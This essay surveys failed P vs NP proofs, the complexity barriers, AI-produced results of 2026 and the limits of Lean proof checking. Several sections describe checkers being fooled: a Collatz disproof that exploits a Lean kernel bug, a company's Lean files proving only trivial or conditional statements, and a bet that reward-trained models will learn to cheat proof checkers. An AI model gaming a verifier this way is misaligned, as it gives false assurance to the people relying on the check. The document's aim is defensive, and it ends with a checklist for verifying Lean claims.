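A constraint satisfaction problem has n variables, each with d possible values, and a set of constraints that permit only some combinations. Sudoku, for example, has 81 variables and nine values. Exhaustive search tries up to dⁿ combinations. In *SAT requires exhaustive search*, Xu and Zhou (2025) set the number of constraints in Model RB so that the expected number of solutions is 1/2. They show that at least a sixth of the resulting problems have exactly one solution. A small change to one constraint can then turn a problem with one solution into a problem with none, or the reverse.

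Xu and Zhou run into trouble when they move from these problems to algorithms. They assume that any method works by "dividing the original problem into subproblems". If an algorithm takes dᶜⁿ steps, where c is less than 1, then with one variable fewer it takes dᶜ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ steps, which is smaller by a factor of dᶜ. They conclude that the algorithm needs only about dᶜ subproblems, each made by giving some variable x a particular value. Since dᶜ is much smaller than d, the algorithm leaves most values of x untried, and it wouldn't detect a change to one constraint that creates or destroys a solution at one of those values.

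But the running time of an algorithm doesn't reveal how it works, and it may not try values at all. A small example of linear equations shows this. In arithmetic modulo 7, only the remainder after division by 7 counts. Take the equations

x + y = 5, x − y = 1 and x + 2y = c.

Adding the first two equations gives 2x = 6, so x = 3 and y = 2. The third equation then holds if c = 0 and fails if c = 1. An algorithm that tried only x = 0 and x = 1 would find no solution in either case, so it couldn't tell the two cases apart. By Xu and Zhou's reasoning, linear equations would need exhaustive search. But elimination solves them quickly, with any number of variables, without trying values.

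Their main theorem, which they prove for constraints on two variables, also has a direct counterexample. Allender (2025), in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem*, points out that Ryan Williams had published a faster algorithm for this case two decades earlier. The algorithm splits the variables into three equal groups and makes a vertex for every way of assigning values to one group. An edge joins two vertices from different groups if their values break no constraint. Since each constraint involves at most two variables, the solutions correspond exactly to the triangles in this graph. Fast matrix multiplication can find a triangle without checking every triple, so the algorithm takes about d to the power 0.8n steps. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists, among OpenAI's October results, a way to multiply m × m matrices in about m to the power 2.25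 steps, which would lower Williams's exponent to about 0.75n.

Critics had objected to the assumption long before the paper reached a journal. *Evaluating the Claims of “SAT Requires Exhaustive Search”* (Chavrimootoo, He and colleagues, December 2023) reported a flaw in the main theorems. Dong, Zhou and Xu replied the following month in *Further Explanations on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2024). They were right that known shortcuts for 3-SAT don't contradict their result, which concerns formulas with long brackets. But they answered the objection to the assumption by saying that searching through the possible solutions is "the sole method" for solving these problems exactly. They added that nobody can draw conclusions about infinitely many algorithms without assumptions, and gave the example of the halting problem, whose proof they said needs the Church–Turing thesis.

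The comparison with the Church–Turing thesis doesn't help Xu and Zhou. Alan Turing proved that no Turing machine can decide, for every program, whether it halts. His theorem holds without the thesis, which only connects Turing machines to other kinds of computer. Complexity theorists also define P and NP using Turing machines, so a proof of P ≠ NP has to cover all Turing machines. With their assumption, Xu and Zhou's theorem covers at most one family of algorithms.

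They also objected that Williams's algorithm uses a lot of memory, and that researchers don't include such methods when they discuss exact algorithms. Allender replied that the theorem sets no limit on memory and that more than 500 papers cite the algorithm. Allender also drew a comparison with linear programming. In the 1970s, practitioners had decades of experience with variants of one method, the simplex algorithm, and someone who studied only those variants might have "proved" the problem hard. Then Leonid Khachiyan found a fast algorithm of a completely different kind.

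*SAT requires exhaustive search* appeared in *Frontiers of Computer Science* in 2025. Xu is a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal but, according to the paper, took no part in the decision to accept it. The editor-in-chief found no evidence of misconduct and declined to retract the paper. The journal did publish *Comment on "SAT requires exhaustive search"* (2026), in which Allender and Williams write that the argument "falls far short of a proof". An appendix to the original paper quotes the mathematician Gregory Chaitin as calling the work "truly revolutionary". Chaitin told Allender that the quotation was out of context and that he hadn't read the paper.

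### Three barriers

Readers can sometimes reject a claimed proof of P ≠ NP without finding its mistake. Three *barrier results* each show that a class of methods can't settle the question, so a proof that uses only methods from one of these classes must contain an error.

The oldest barrier is *relativisation*. An oracle is an imaginary black box that answers a fixed kind of question in one step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP equal when every machine can consult it, and another that makes them different. A proof of P ≠ NP that works no matter which oracle the machines have would also prove P ≠ NP with the first oracle, where the statement is false. A reader can check a claimed proof by giving every machine in it the first oracle and looking for a step that stops working.

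The usual choice for this oracle can also solve any constraint satisfaction problem in one step. In Xu and Zhou's argument, only the assumption about subproblems would exclude a machine that used it. The rest of the argument doesn't concern what a machine can do in one step, so the theorem depends entirely on that assumption.

In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described a barrier called *natural proofs*, which concerns circuits, or networks of logic gates. Many proofs that a function needs a large circuit rely on a property that a good share of random functions have, that no function with a small circuit has, and that a computer can test for quickly from the function's table of values. Modern ciphers rely on pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits and which no quick test can distinguish from random ones. A test for such a property would distinguish them, and so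 would break a lot of cryptography. If strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, no proof of this kind can show that NP problems need large circuits. A reader can therefore ask which property a claimed proof uses to show that a problem is hard, and whether a random function would have it too.

Some proofs avoid the relativisation barrier by turning logic into algebra. "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The formula then also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1, which the proof can use. The theorem IP = PSPACE, about what a prover can convince a sceptical verifier of, has a proof like this. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson found a third barrier, *algebrisation*. They gave some of the machines an algebraic extension of the oracle, which also answers questions at the extra points. The known algebraic proofs still work in this setting,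 but no proof of P ≠ NP can. A reader can check a claimed proof in the same way as for relativisation, but with the stronger oracle.

A proof that gets past the barriers can still be wrong, and people who claim to have got past them are often mistaken. Dong, Zhou and Xu write that their kind of diagonalisation naturally avoids relativisation and natural proofs. Their claim about relativisation would be stronger if they named the step that fails when the machines have an oracle and explained why it fails.

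### More submissions and the same mistakes

Lance Fortnow, who has written a popular book about P versus NP, used to receive about one claimed proof a month. In April 2025 he reported in Computational Complexity's *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025) that he had received seven in two weeks. If proofs arrived independently at the old rate, the chance of receiving seven or more in a given two weeks would be less than one in a million, so the increase was probably not just luck. Fortnow suggested only that it might be "an artifact of the crazy world we live in", and didn't blame AI. Aaronson came closer to blaming AI that August, in a post that called Xu and Zhou's paper "nonsense". He wrote that similar papers used to arrive every week, and that "in the ChatGPT era" they arrived every day. Neither counted how many of the authors had used a chatbot.

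Fortnow sorts the papers into three kinds. Some argue that a machine must search a large space of solutions. Others give an algorithm that works on a small test case, and the rest recast a mathematical question in philosophical or physical terms.

Language models can also wrongly assume that a machine must check everything. A commenter on Fortnow's post asked Gemini 2.5 Pro how many logic gates a circuit needs to detect any of m particular cliques, each with k vertices. The model argued correctly that one clique takes about k² gates, because the circuit has to look at every edge, but then concluded that m cliques take about mk². A circuit can share work between cliques, so the separate gate counts don't simply add up. Multiplying two n × n matrices shows how much sharing can save. Computing the n² entries separately takes about n multiplications each, or n³ in total, yet the method from OpenAI's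 October release needs only about n to the power 2.25 steps. Gemini did note that its argument was weaker when the cliques overlap heavily, as they do in the real clique problem.

Other proofs establish something true but weaker than P ≠ NP. Two commenters on the same post wrote nearly identical arguments. They list all the machines that run in polynomial time, M₁, M₂ and so on, and define a problem whose answer, on inputs assigned to Mᵢ, is always the opposite of what Mᵢ outputs. No machine on the list solves this problem, so it lies outside P. Another commenter objected that nobody can list exactly those machines, but a list of machines with built-in time limits avoids this difficulty. Researchers have known since the 1960s that some problems lie outside P. A proof of P ≠ NP also needs the problem to be in NP, and neither commenter gave a quick way to check a "yes" answer. Simulating the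 machines doesn't provide one, because it can take n², n³ or n¹⁰⁰ steps, with no fixed power that covers them all. One of the two accused the other of copying, and a third person suggested that both had used ChatGPT.

One of them also claimed to have checked the proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. A reader who opened the file found a theorem called "P_not_equal_NP" whose entire statement was "True".

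Some claimed proofs that P = NP measure an algorithm's running time against the size of a number in the input, but P is defined by running time relative to the input's length. One commenter's algorithm runs through all the numbers up to c. Because the input gives c in binary, a c with only 100 binary digits can require about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

A model can also hide a gap by citing a lemma that doesn't exist, as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did in First Proof's second batch. In a proof of P ≠ NP, the invented lemma may be nearly as strong as the theorem. For example, a draft might cite a "known result" that satisfiability takes at least n¹⁰ steps. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow suggests first trying to prove the much easier claim that satisfiability has no quadratic algorithm, and predicts that anyone who tries will fail. A reader who knows that even this weaker bound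 is unproven can suspect the citation before looking it up.

Fortnow advises authors to give their paper to a reasoning model with the prompt "Give me a critical review of this paper". He writes that an author who can't convince an AI is unlikely to convince him. This may filter out some bad proofs, but a chatbot's approval is little evidence that a proof is correct. The commenter with the Coq file reported that ChatGPT had reviewed the work in detail and found no logical errors.

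### Results that held in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the *exponential time hypothesis* is false (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above 0, where n is the number of variables. The proof gives an algorithm that works for clauses of any fixed length, and the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n. In 2023 GPT-4 had suggested the hypothesis as a possible starting point for proving P ≠ NP. That would have been circular even then, because the hypothesis already implies P ≠ NP.

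The result is far from showing that P = NP. It doesn't give a faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT produces too many variables. The best known algorithms for it still take about 2ⁿ steps. The result doesn't directly refute Xu and Zhou's claim about satisfiability either, because their claim allows brackets of unlimited length. Williams's algorithm remains the direct counterexample to their theorem on constraint problems.

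VP ≠ VNP, proved in November, is a closer comparison with the failed proofs because it rules out every method of a certain kind. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both add up one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half the products a minus sign. A 20 × 20 matrix has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. Elimination uses the signs to find the determinant in a few thousand steps. The theorem shows that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n matrix in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of n.

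According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of 2 to a power that grows like (log n)⁴ᐟ³, or equivalently n to a power that grows like the cube root of log n. This outgrows every fixed power of n, but slowly. Ignoring the constant in the exponent, the bound is only n¹⁰ even at n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Aaronson gives OpenAI's bound as slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, and notes that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps.

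The theorem doesn't imply P ≠ NP because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. One can easily test whether an algebraic circuit computes a nonzero polynomial by plugging in random numbers, because a nonzero polynomial rarely gives zero. The matching question for logical formulas is satisfiability, where random guesses are useless because a long formula may be true for just one assignment. Many specialists expected a proof to use algebraic geometry, as Ketan Mulmuley's geometric complexity theory programme did in trying to prove a central case of this result, but Anthropic's proof uses almost none.

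Other results from the same month concern algorithms. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that finds it in time proportional to the size of the network, without using randomness. The previous best such method was slower by a factor that grows with the network but never exceeds about 4 in practice. Closing this gap had been an open problem for decades. The three write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then checked and simplified the proof.

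Aaronson also reported an AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. Lean has checked the proof, and human experts have worked through it. Yupan Liu, with help from AI, proved that QIP(2) = PSPACE, which means two messages are enough for a prover to convince a quantum verifier of the answer to any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory.

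Each of these theorems is proved for every case in its statement, and this separates them from the failed proofs more than the amount of human help does. Experts steered GPT-4 towards its conclusion in 2023, but the prompt for the AdaBoost counterexample also contained much of the strategy, and that counterexample works. An algebraic circuit is a precisely defined list of operations, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP applies to all circuits below a certain size, including those nobody has thought of. Xu and Zhou's proof applies only to algorithms that fit their description. The task is easier for a new algorithm, since the proof only has to show that this one method works and how long it takes.

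Other people could also check and rework the 2026 proofs. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of the exponential time result, with a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic published its own version, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each wrote simpler ones, and Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams agreed to study the original. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with Lean files too. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that no mathematician had yet gone through all of Anthropic's proof on November 26, so the computer check came before a full human one.

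Results about P and NP are usually harder to put into Lean. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short formula made of simple bit operations. On paper, nobody bothers to prove that a computer can evaluate the formula in polynomial time, because it is obvious. Lean requires a long, tedious proof about how a Turing machine would do it. VP ≠ VNP avoids much of this work because it involves counting only additions and multiplications.

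### How near a proof of P ≠ NP is

P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow published *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* in Computational Complexity. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but writes, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". He compares pointing language models at the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

Aaronson is much more hopeful. After the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, he wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP might come the next day or in a year, and that nobody knew. A day later he described feeling "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof was "not far". Separately, his confidence that P ≠ NP is true fell from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis failed, and rose to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proofs.

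Fortnow's main argument is that fast algorithms can work in ways that have nothing to do with searching. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch made up a method for finding cliques that computes the graph's eigenvalues and compares those in prime-numbered positions. It doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out this method and infinitely many others. A commenter objected that Turing's short proof for the halting problem also rules out infinitely many algorithms. The commenter is right that the infinite number of algorithms isn't an obstacle by itself, but Turing's proof uses diagonalisation, which still works when machines have an oracle, and relativisation results show that no such argument can settle P versus NP.

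AI has progressed faster than Fortnow predicted. In June he wrote of a "huge chasm" between Erdős's problems and the Millennium Prize problems, but by the end of November models had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. He also complained in June that no AI would give him a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. In October he explained why such proofs are hard, then added that OpenAI had just released one for a major theorem about computing with very little memory. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he still expects P versus NP to need new techniques that AI won't find on its own.

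A commenter called Patrick made a different argument in reply to the December post. He argued that if AI can soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, Fortnow must be confident that people wouldn't solve the problem in centuries. That is a good reason to doubt "in my lifetime", but it isn't evidence that a proof is close, and the results so far provide little such evidence. OpenAI's model solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it attempted for the October release, and Fortnow judged that none of the solutions brought P versus NP any closer. VP ≠ VNP is a real advance on a related question, but according to 张, Varun Kanade, a computer scientist at Oxford, agrees with Fortnow that the original problem still needs new methods.

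Aaronson's feeling rests mostly on how quickly other problems have been solved. A better sign would be progress on the easier questions that Fortnow lists, such as whether satisfiability has a quadratic algorithm. A proof that it doesn't would still be far from a proof of P ≠ NP, but it would have to apply to general algorithms, which current methods don't.

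## What proof checking establishes and what it misses

Most of the major AI proofs of late 2026 came with Lean files, and mathematicians often accepted the theorems before anyone had read the arguments. That trust is usually justified. But in July 2026 Lean accepted a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and in September a company released Lean files for all six Millennium Prize problems that were still open, and none of these files settled the problem it was named after.

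### What follows when Lean accepts a proof

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof and has no bug that affects it, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any premises written into the statement. The reader doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof or understand why the argument works. This is why the Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the Riemann proof so quickly.

A formal statement can still differ from the intended theorem because of one small detail. Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n ≥ 2, the fraction 4/n equals 1/x + 1/y + 1/z for some positive whole numbers x, y and z. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Suppose someone states this in Lean using its whole-number division, which rounds down. Then 4/n is 0 for every n above 4, and 1/2 is also 0, so x = y = z = 2 always works. The cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Lean would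 accept a correct proof of a few lines, but that proof would not help to prove the conjecture.

### Six Millennium problems for $59,904

On August 30, 2026, the company AIX Global Innovations uploaded a 54-page paper claiming to have solved the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP and the other four Millennium problems then open. The company put the cost at $59,904 of rented time on IBM's quantum computers. Two days later it released a Lean package meant to let anyone verify the results. *AIX Global Innovations Claims to Have Solved All Six Millennium Prize Problems* (Ivezic, 2026) examines the package and finds that it proves none of the six results. Ivezic is a quantum-computing consultant who had already criticised an earlier claim by the company, but the main evidence is the output of AIX's own audit script, included in the package, which marks four of the six final results as conditional.

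A conditional theorem has the form "if A, then B", and Lean checks only the step from A to B. AIX's Riemann theorem assumes that every relevant zero of the zeta function corresponds to a point in the spectrum of a self-adjoint operator. Such a spectrum contains only real numbers, so the zeros would have to lie on the critical line, as the Riemann hypothesis states. Mathematicians have known this route for about a century, and the hard part is finding the operator and proving the correspondence. The P ≠ NP theorem assumes, among other things, a way to turn every polynomial-time algorithm into a refutation of limited size. Xu and Zhou's proof also failed at a claim about all algorithms. AIX attributes its premises to a proprietary "governed spectral oracle" and doesn't prove them.

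The audit marks the remaining two results as closed, meaning that they have no unproved premises. The one for Navier–Stokes is only a definition. It writes down what would have to be proved and stops there. The "Hodge" theorem is a real theorem with a complete proof, but it states that combining the lists [1, 1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1] by an operation called convolution gives [1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1]. This is the same calculation as

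(1 + x + x² + x³)(1 + x + x²) = 1 + 2x + 3x² + 3x³ + 2x⁴ + x⁵.

The six coefficients describe one geometric space. The Hodge conjecture concerns every smooth projective complex variety, a huge class of shapes defined by polynomial equations, so a multiplication for one of them does not come close to proving it.

AIX stressed that Lean's axiom report was clean. The report lists the axioms a theorem depends on and reveals any gap filled with the placeholder "sorry". However, it doesn't list premises that are part of the theorem, so "If P, then P" has a clean report whatever P is.

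Ivezic also points out that AIX's code contains theorems named after the Navier–Stokes, Hodge and Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer problems, which belong to three different branches of mathematics. Their two-line proofs are identical except for the name, which a reader who knows no Lean could have noticed. Each theorem assumes that a property called "Tower.declInv" passes from every n to n + 1 and concludes that it holds for all n. AIX invented the property, and nobody outside the company has audited its definition.

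Custom definitions have caused similar trouble before. In June 2026 someone advertised a Lean proof that P = NP, and the next day a critic showed that the project's main statement had first been defined as "True". A later version replaced it with an axiom unconnected to the actual complexity classes.

### The Collatz disproof

The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the conjecture, written with help from AI, that had no gaps and that the kernel accepted. The kernel was wrong to accept it, because the file used a bug to prove a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have produced an accepted proof that the conjecture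 is true.

Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from an account by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The bug concerned nested inductive types. To define an inductive type, an author lists its constructors, which are the ways to build its members. For instance, a tree can be a node with a list of smaller trees attached, and this definition is nested because trees appear inside lists. The kernel checks a nested definition by generating an auxiliary type, here for lists of trees, and checking that. Some types have a "phantom" parameter, which their constructors never mention. The kernel left these parameters out of the auxiliary type, so it never checked the expressions supplied for them. Kumar's file supplied a malformed expression for a phantom parameter and used it to derive the contradiction.

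Someone writing an ordinary proof wouldn't run into this bug by accident, because the part of Lean that reads source code does check those expressions and would have rejected the bad one. But a Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and Kumar's file used one to send the definition straight to the kernel.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. An hour later Lean's developers pushed a fix that makes the kernel check the missing expressions, and they released a corrected version, 4.32.2, the same day. The release notes from Lean (2026) credit Kumar with discovering the bug. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar knew what the file was doing and used it "cheekily" to launch a company. The company uses Candle, a formally verified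 proof checker that Kumar co-wrote. The commenter adds that anyone who reviewed the Collatz file could find the cheat, and that Claude could too.

The usual protection against a kernel bug is to run the proof through a second checker, but the Collatz file had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda did check the phantom parameter, but an unrelated bug let through the kind of malformed expression that Kumar's file put there. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and the fix came a week before anyone reported the Lean kernel bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner suggests that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available.

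A second checker therefore still helps, since fooling both took two separate bugs, but both have to be up to date and written independently. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code. Lean's developers have since turned the Collatz trick into a public test, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, in which 15 of 19 programs, including lean4lean, reject the bad file. Only an old version of the official kernel and "parse-only" accept it. One of the other two programs crashes.

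Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug that summer, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The fix came six days before the one for Kumar's Collatz bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 marking an absurdly short proof of the theorem as correct. That flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The security firm came across it while testing GPT-5.6 for code review.

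The tool Comparator blocks many tricks of this kind. It processes an untrusted file in isolation, exports the finished proof as plain data and compares the proved theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. It stops Hulin's bug but didn't stop Kumar's.

Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post, have bet $256 on whether something similar will fool experts. Max bets that within a year an AI-written Lean proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and withstand at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone finds the flaw, because developers train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and such training has often taught models to cheat. Thomas, a Lean programmer, also expects cheating but thinks experts will catch it quickly, because an exploit tends to look odd under some form of inspection. For example, writing the bad Collatz definition back out as source code produces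 an error.

Thomas's argument is convincing for a short file. Thomas worries more about an exploit in a very large file, and models can now produce tens of millions of lines. Nobody will read a proof of that size, so protection has to come mostly from running several independent checkers.

### A checked theorem with a misprinted proof

OpenAI's August paper with ten results contains an error that Lean could not have caught. Chapter 6 concerns games in which a referee sends a question to each of two players, who can't communicate but share an entangled quantum state. OpenAI proves that if their best chance of winning one round is 1 − ε, with ε above 0, then their chance of winning all of n independent rounds falls exponentially with n. This isn't obvious, because each player sees all their questions at once and can coordinate their answers across rounds.

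The proof assumes that some strategy wins all n rounds too often, and turns it into a strategy for a single round that beats the best possible one. The first step is to pick a small set D of rounds such that players who win every round in D will probably win a typical remaining round too. In their audit of the paper, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki report that the chapter prints a condition the wrong way round in this part of the argument.

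The direction matters because of how the selection works. It starts with D empty and a small fixed number δ. As long as the players' average chance of winning a remaining round, given that they have won those in D, is below 1 − δ, at least one remaining round has a chance below 1 − δ, and the selection adds that round to D. Each addition multiplies the probability of winning every round in D by less than 1 − δ. This probability cannot fall below θ, the chance of winning all n rounds, so the process stops after at most ln(1/θ)/δ additions.

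For example, suppose there are 1,000 rounds, the players win them all with probability e⁻⁵ (about 0.7%), and δ is 0.1. Then D has at most 50 rounds, and if the players win those, their average chance of winning each remaining round is at least 90%. If the condition is reversed, the procedure adds rounds that the players are likely to win. Adding a round that they always win doesn't change the probability of winning every round in D, so nothing limits the size of D and the argument fails.

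Lean couldn't catch the reversed condition in the printed chapter because it checked a separate formal proof. It would have rejected a step in that proof that relied on the reversed condition, so the error doesn't affect the theorem. A specialist can quickly correct the text, but the error can mislead a student learning the method from the chapter or anyone adapting the printed argument to a new problem.

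Later papers give some further support, though not equally. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026), a preprint by Song, greatly improves the theorem by replacing ε¹³ in the exponent with ε³. But it assumes the selection lemma from Chapter 6, so it doesn't test the proof. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (Jain, 2026) reaches the same rate by a different argument and states the condition in the correct direction. If the probability of winning all the rounds checked so far isn't too small, the remaining rounds must still have a definite average chance of being lost.

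Henry Yuen, who proved the strongest earlier theorem of this kind in 2016, presumed that OpenAI's result was correct, partly because of the Lean proof. But in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) adds, "that doesn't give me any understanding". Yuen complains that the chapter explains routine material at length but introduces its crucial idea, a way of aligning the quantum states, deep in the text as if it were obvious. Yuen would normally suspect a paper written this way of hiding something. The Lean proof removes that suspicion, but Yuen can't learn from it why anyone would have tried the approach or what else the approach could be used to prove.

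### A problem stated wrongly at the source

The statement of Erdős problem 75 was wrong before anyone could have formalised it. The Aletheia team learned that Bloom's site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out the limit on the number of vertices.

If someone had written the printed question in Lean, the formal statement would have matched both the website and Erdős's own words, so even a careful reader comparing them would have missed the mistake. The only ways to catch it were to compare several of Erdős's papers or to ask someone who knew the problem.

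Errors of this kind are probably more common among solved problems than open ones, because leaving out a condition often makes a problem easier, and a model that attempts hundreds of problems will mostly solve the easy ones. Most of Aletheia's technically correct answers were to questions Erdős hadn't meant to ask. A surprisingly short solution to an old problem is thus a good reason to check the original sources.

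Proof checkers don't test whether a theorem is new. Lean would accept GPT-5's proof about clique-avoiding codes just as it would accept Alon's. At most, a dated Lean file shows that someone had a complete proof by a certain day. Lance Fortnow observes in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation of it. A time-stamp can help settle who finished first, but it doesn't show whose ideas the proof contains.

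### Checking a Lean claim

Checking what a Lean file proves can take much less time than reading the proof. One mathematician reported checking a 1,076-line AI-written Lean file in under five minutes. Lean's kernel checks the proof, so a person needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line or two to state, however long the proof is. A statement about P and NP takes much longer to check because the reader also has to examine the definitions of Turing machines and running time.

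The failures above suggest these checks:

1. Find the theorem that is supposed to be the result and make sure that it is a theorem, not a definition. Read its whole statement, including every premise. If a premise is about as hard to prove as the conclusion, the problem is still open.
2. Look above the theorem for variables and assumptions that also apply to it. Jason Rute warned on Lean Zulip (2025), the forum where Lean users discuss proofs, that a misleading file can be as simple as contradictory assumptions placed before the theorem. If a file assumes that some number is both even and odd, it can prove anything.
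3. Look up every definition in the statement that doesn't come from Mathlib. Try each one on a small case with a known answer, and watch for operations that behave unexpectedly, such as division that rounds down.
4. Ask Lean which axioms the theorem uses. Most of Mathlib relies on just three, called "propext", "Classical.choice" and "Quot.sound". "sorryAx" means there is a gap. Rute accepts that an extra axiom may sometimes stand in for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but thinks that each one makes the proof twice as hard to trust.
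5. Run the proof through Comparator and at least one independently written checker, all in their latest versions. A Lean file can run programs on the reader's computer, so an untrusted one should run in isolation.
6. Compare the statement with the original source of the problem, and with other places where its author stated it. For an important claim, ask a specialist whether it is the right question.
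7. Search separately for earlier proofs, using the vocabulary of the finished argument as well as that of the problem.

AIX's claims fail at the first step, which takes about a minute. The Collatz file would pass the first four steps, because its statement was correct and the flaw was in the checker. Comparator would also have accepted it, and only an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Readers commenting on Fortnow's post think a wrongly written statement is a more likely cause of failure than a bug in the checker, which seems right for files whose authors aren't trying to cheat. One says that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might well find a bug and use it.

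### Language models as referees

Most papers have no Lean version, but a language model can at least read the prose. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* reports the best-known success, in which Google's model found a fatal flaw in a human-written cryptography preprint. The preprint claimed to construct *SNARGs* for every problem in NP from a standard assumption, which had been a major goal of the field. A SNARG (succinct non-interactive argument) is a short message that convinces a reader that a statement is true, for example that a huge formula is satisfiable, and is much quicker to check than the full evidence.

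The construction was supposed to satisfy a definition that required a certain kind of consistency for every choice of random bits, but it guaranteed that consistency only for almost every choice. Cryptographers confirmed the flaw. If consistency fails for just one random string in 2¹⁰⁰, someone who picks a string at random will practically never see a failure, but a security proof that relies on consistency for every string is still invalid.

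The researchers told Gemini to write a review, criticise and revise its findings, and then repeat both steps before giving a final version. This worked better than a plain request to check the proof, which a model can answer with a summary, some praise and a few comments on notation, without returning to a doubtful step. The staged prompt makes the model check its objections against the text again. This should help with errors like the one in the SNARG preprint, where each passage looks fine by itself and the problem appears only when a reader compares them.

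The staged review also raised false alarms, as Wang's models did with the AdaBoost proof. False alarms take up an expert's time, but an objection at least gives the expert a specific place to check, which a report of no errors does not.

How far such a report can be trusted depends on how many of the proofs under review are flawed. Suppose a model flags 80% of flawed proofs and 20% of sound ones. Among 100 papers by careful specialists, of which ten are flawed, it would pass 74, and only two of those would be flawed. Among 100 AI attempts at hard problems, of which 90 are flawed, it would pass 26, and 18 of those (69%) would be flawed. That is about the same as the share of wrong answers among those that passed Aletheia's verifier. A model that helps a journal review papers can therefore be nearly useless for deciding whether an AI proof of a famous conjecture is correct.

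Language models and proof checkers also make different mistakes, so they work well together. Lean's kernel accepted the Collatz file, but Claude detected the cheat when it read the same file. A model could compare a formal statement with the original question, or a printed proof with its Lean version, and report any differences, though a person would still have to decide which ones matter.

### Rules for making claims checkable

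Axel Boldt's proposal of August 2026 would make authors responsible for much of this work. The Leiden Declaration already asks them to disclose their use of language models, to look for earlier work the model didn't cite, and to provide a formal proof where feasible and appropriate. Boldt wants every AI-assisted result to come with a formal proof, an explanation written by a person, and the exact prompts, model version and harness. The formal proof wouldn't have to meet Mathlib's standards, because rewriting a raw proof so others can build on it takes specialised skills.

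The demand for explanations is the best justified. Boldt notes that several referees in First Proof's second batch shared Yuen's complaint that models describe routine steps in exhausting detail and cover the new ones too briefly. Boldt suspects that this comes from training, because routine steps appear many times in the training text and new ones don't. Authors who have to explain the new step themselves also have to understand it, and may then notice a reversed condition or recognise an older argument.

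Boldt anticipates the objection that it is unfair to ask more of authors who use AI than of other mathematicians, and replies that they already do much less work than their colleagues and should face a higher burden of proof, partly to protect journals from a flood of quickly produced papers. Not all of them do less work, though. Wang spent more than a month checking the AdaBoost counterexample. A better reason for the extra requirements is that readers of an AI proof have no author who can say where each idea came from.

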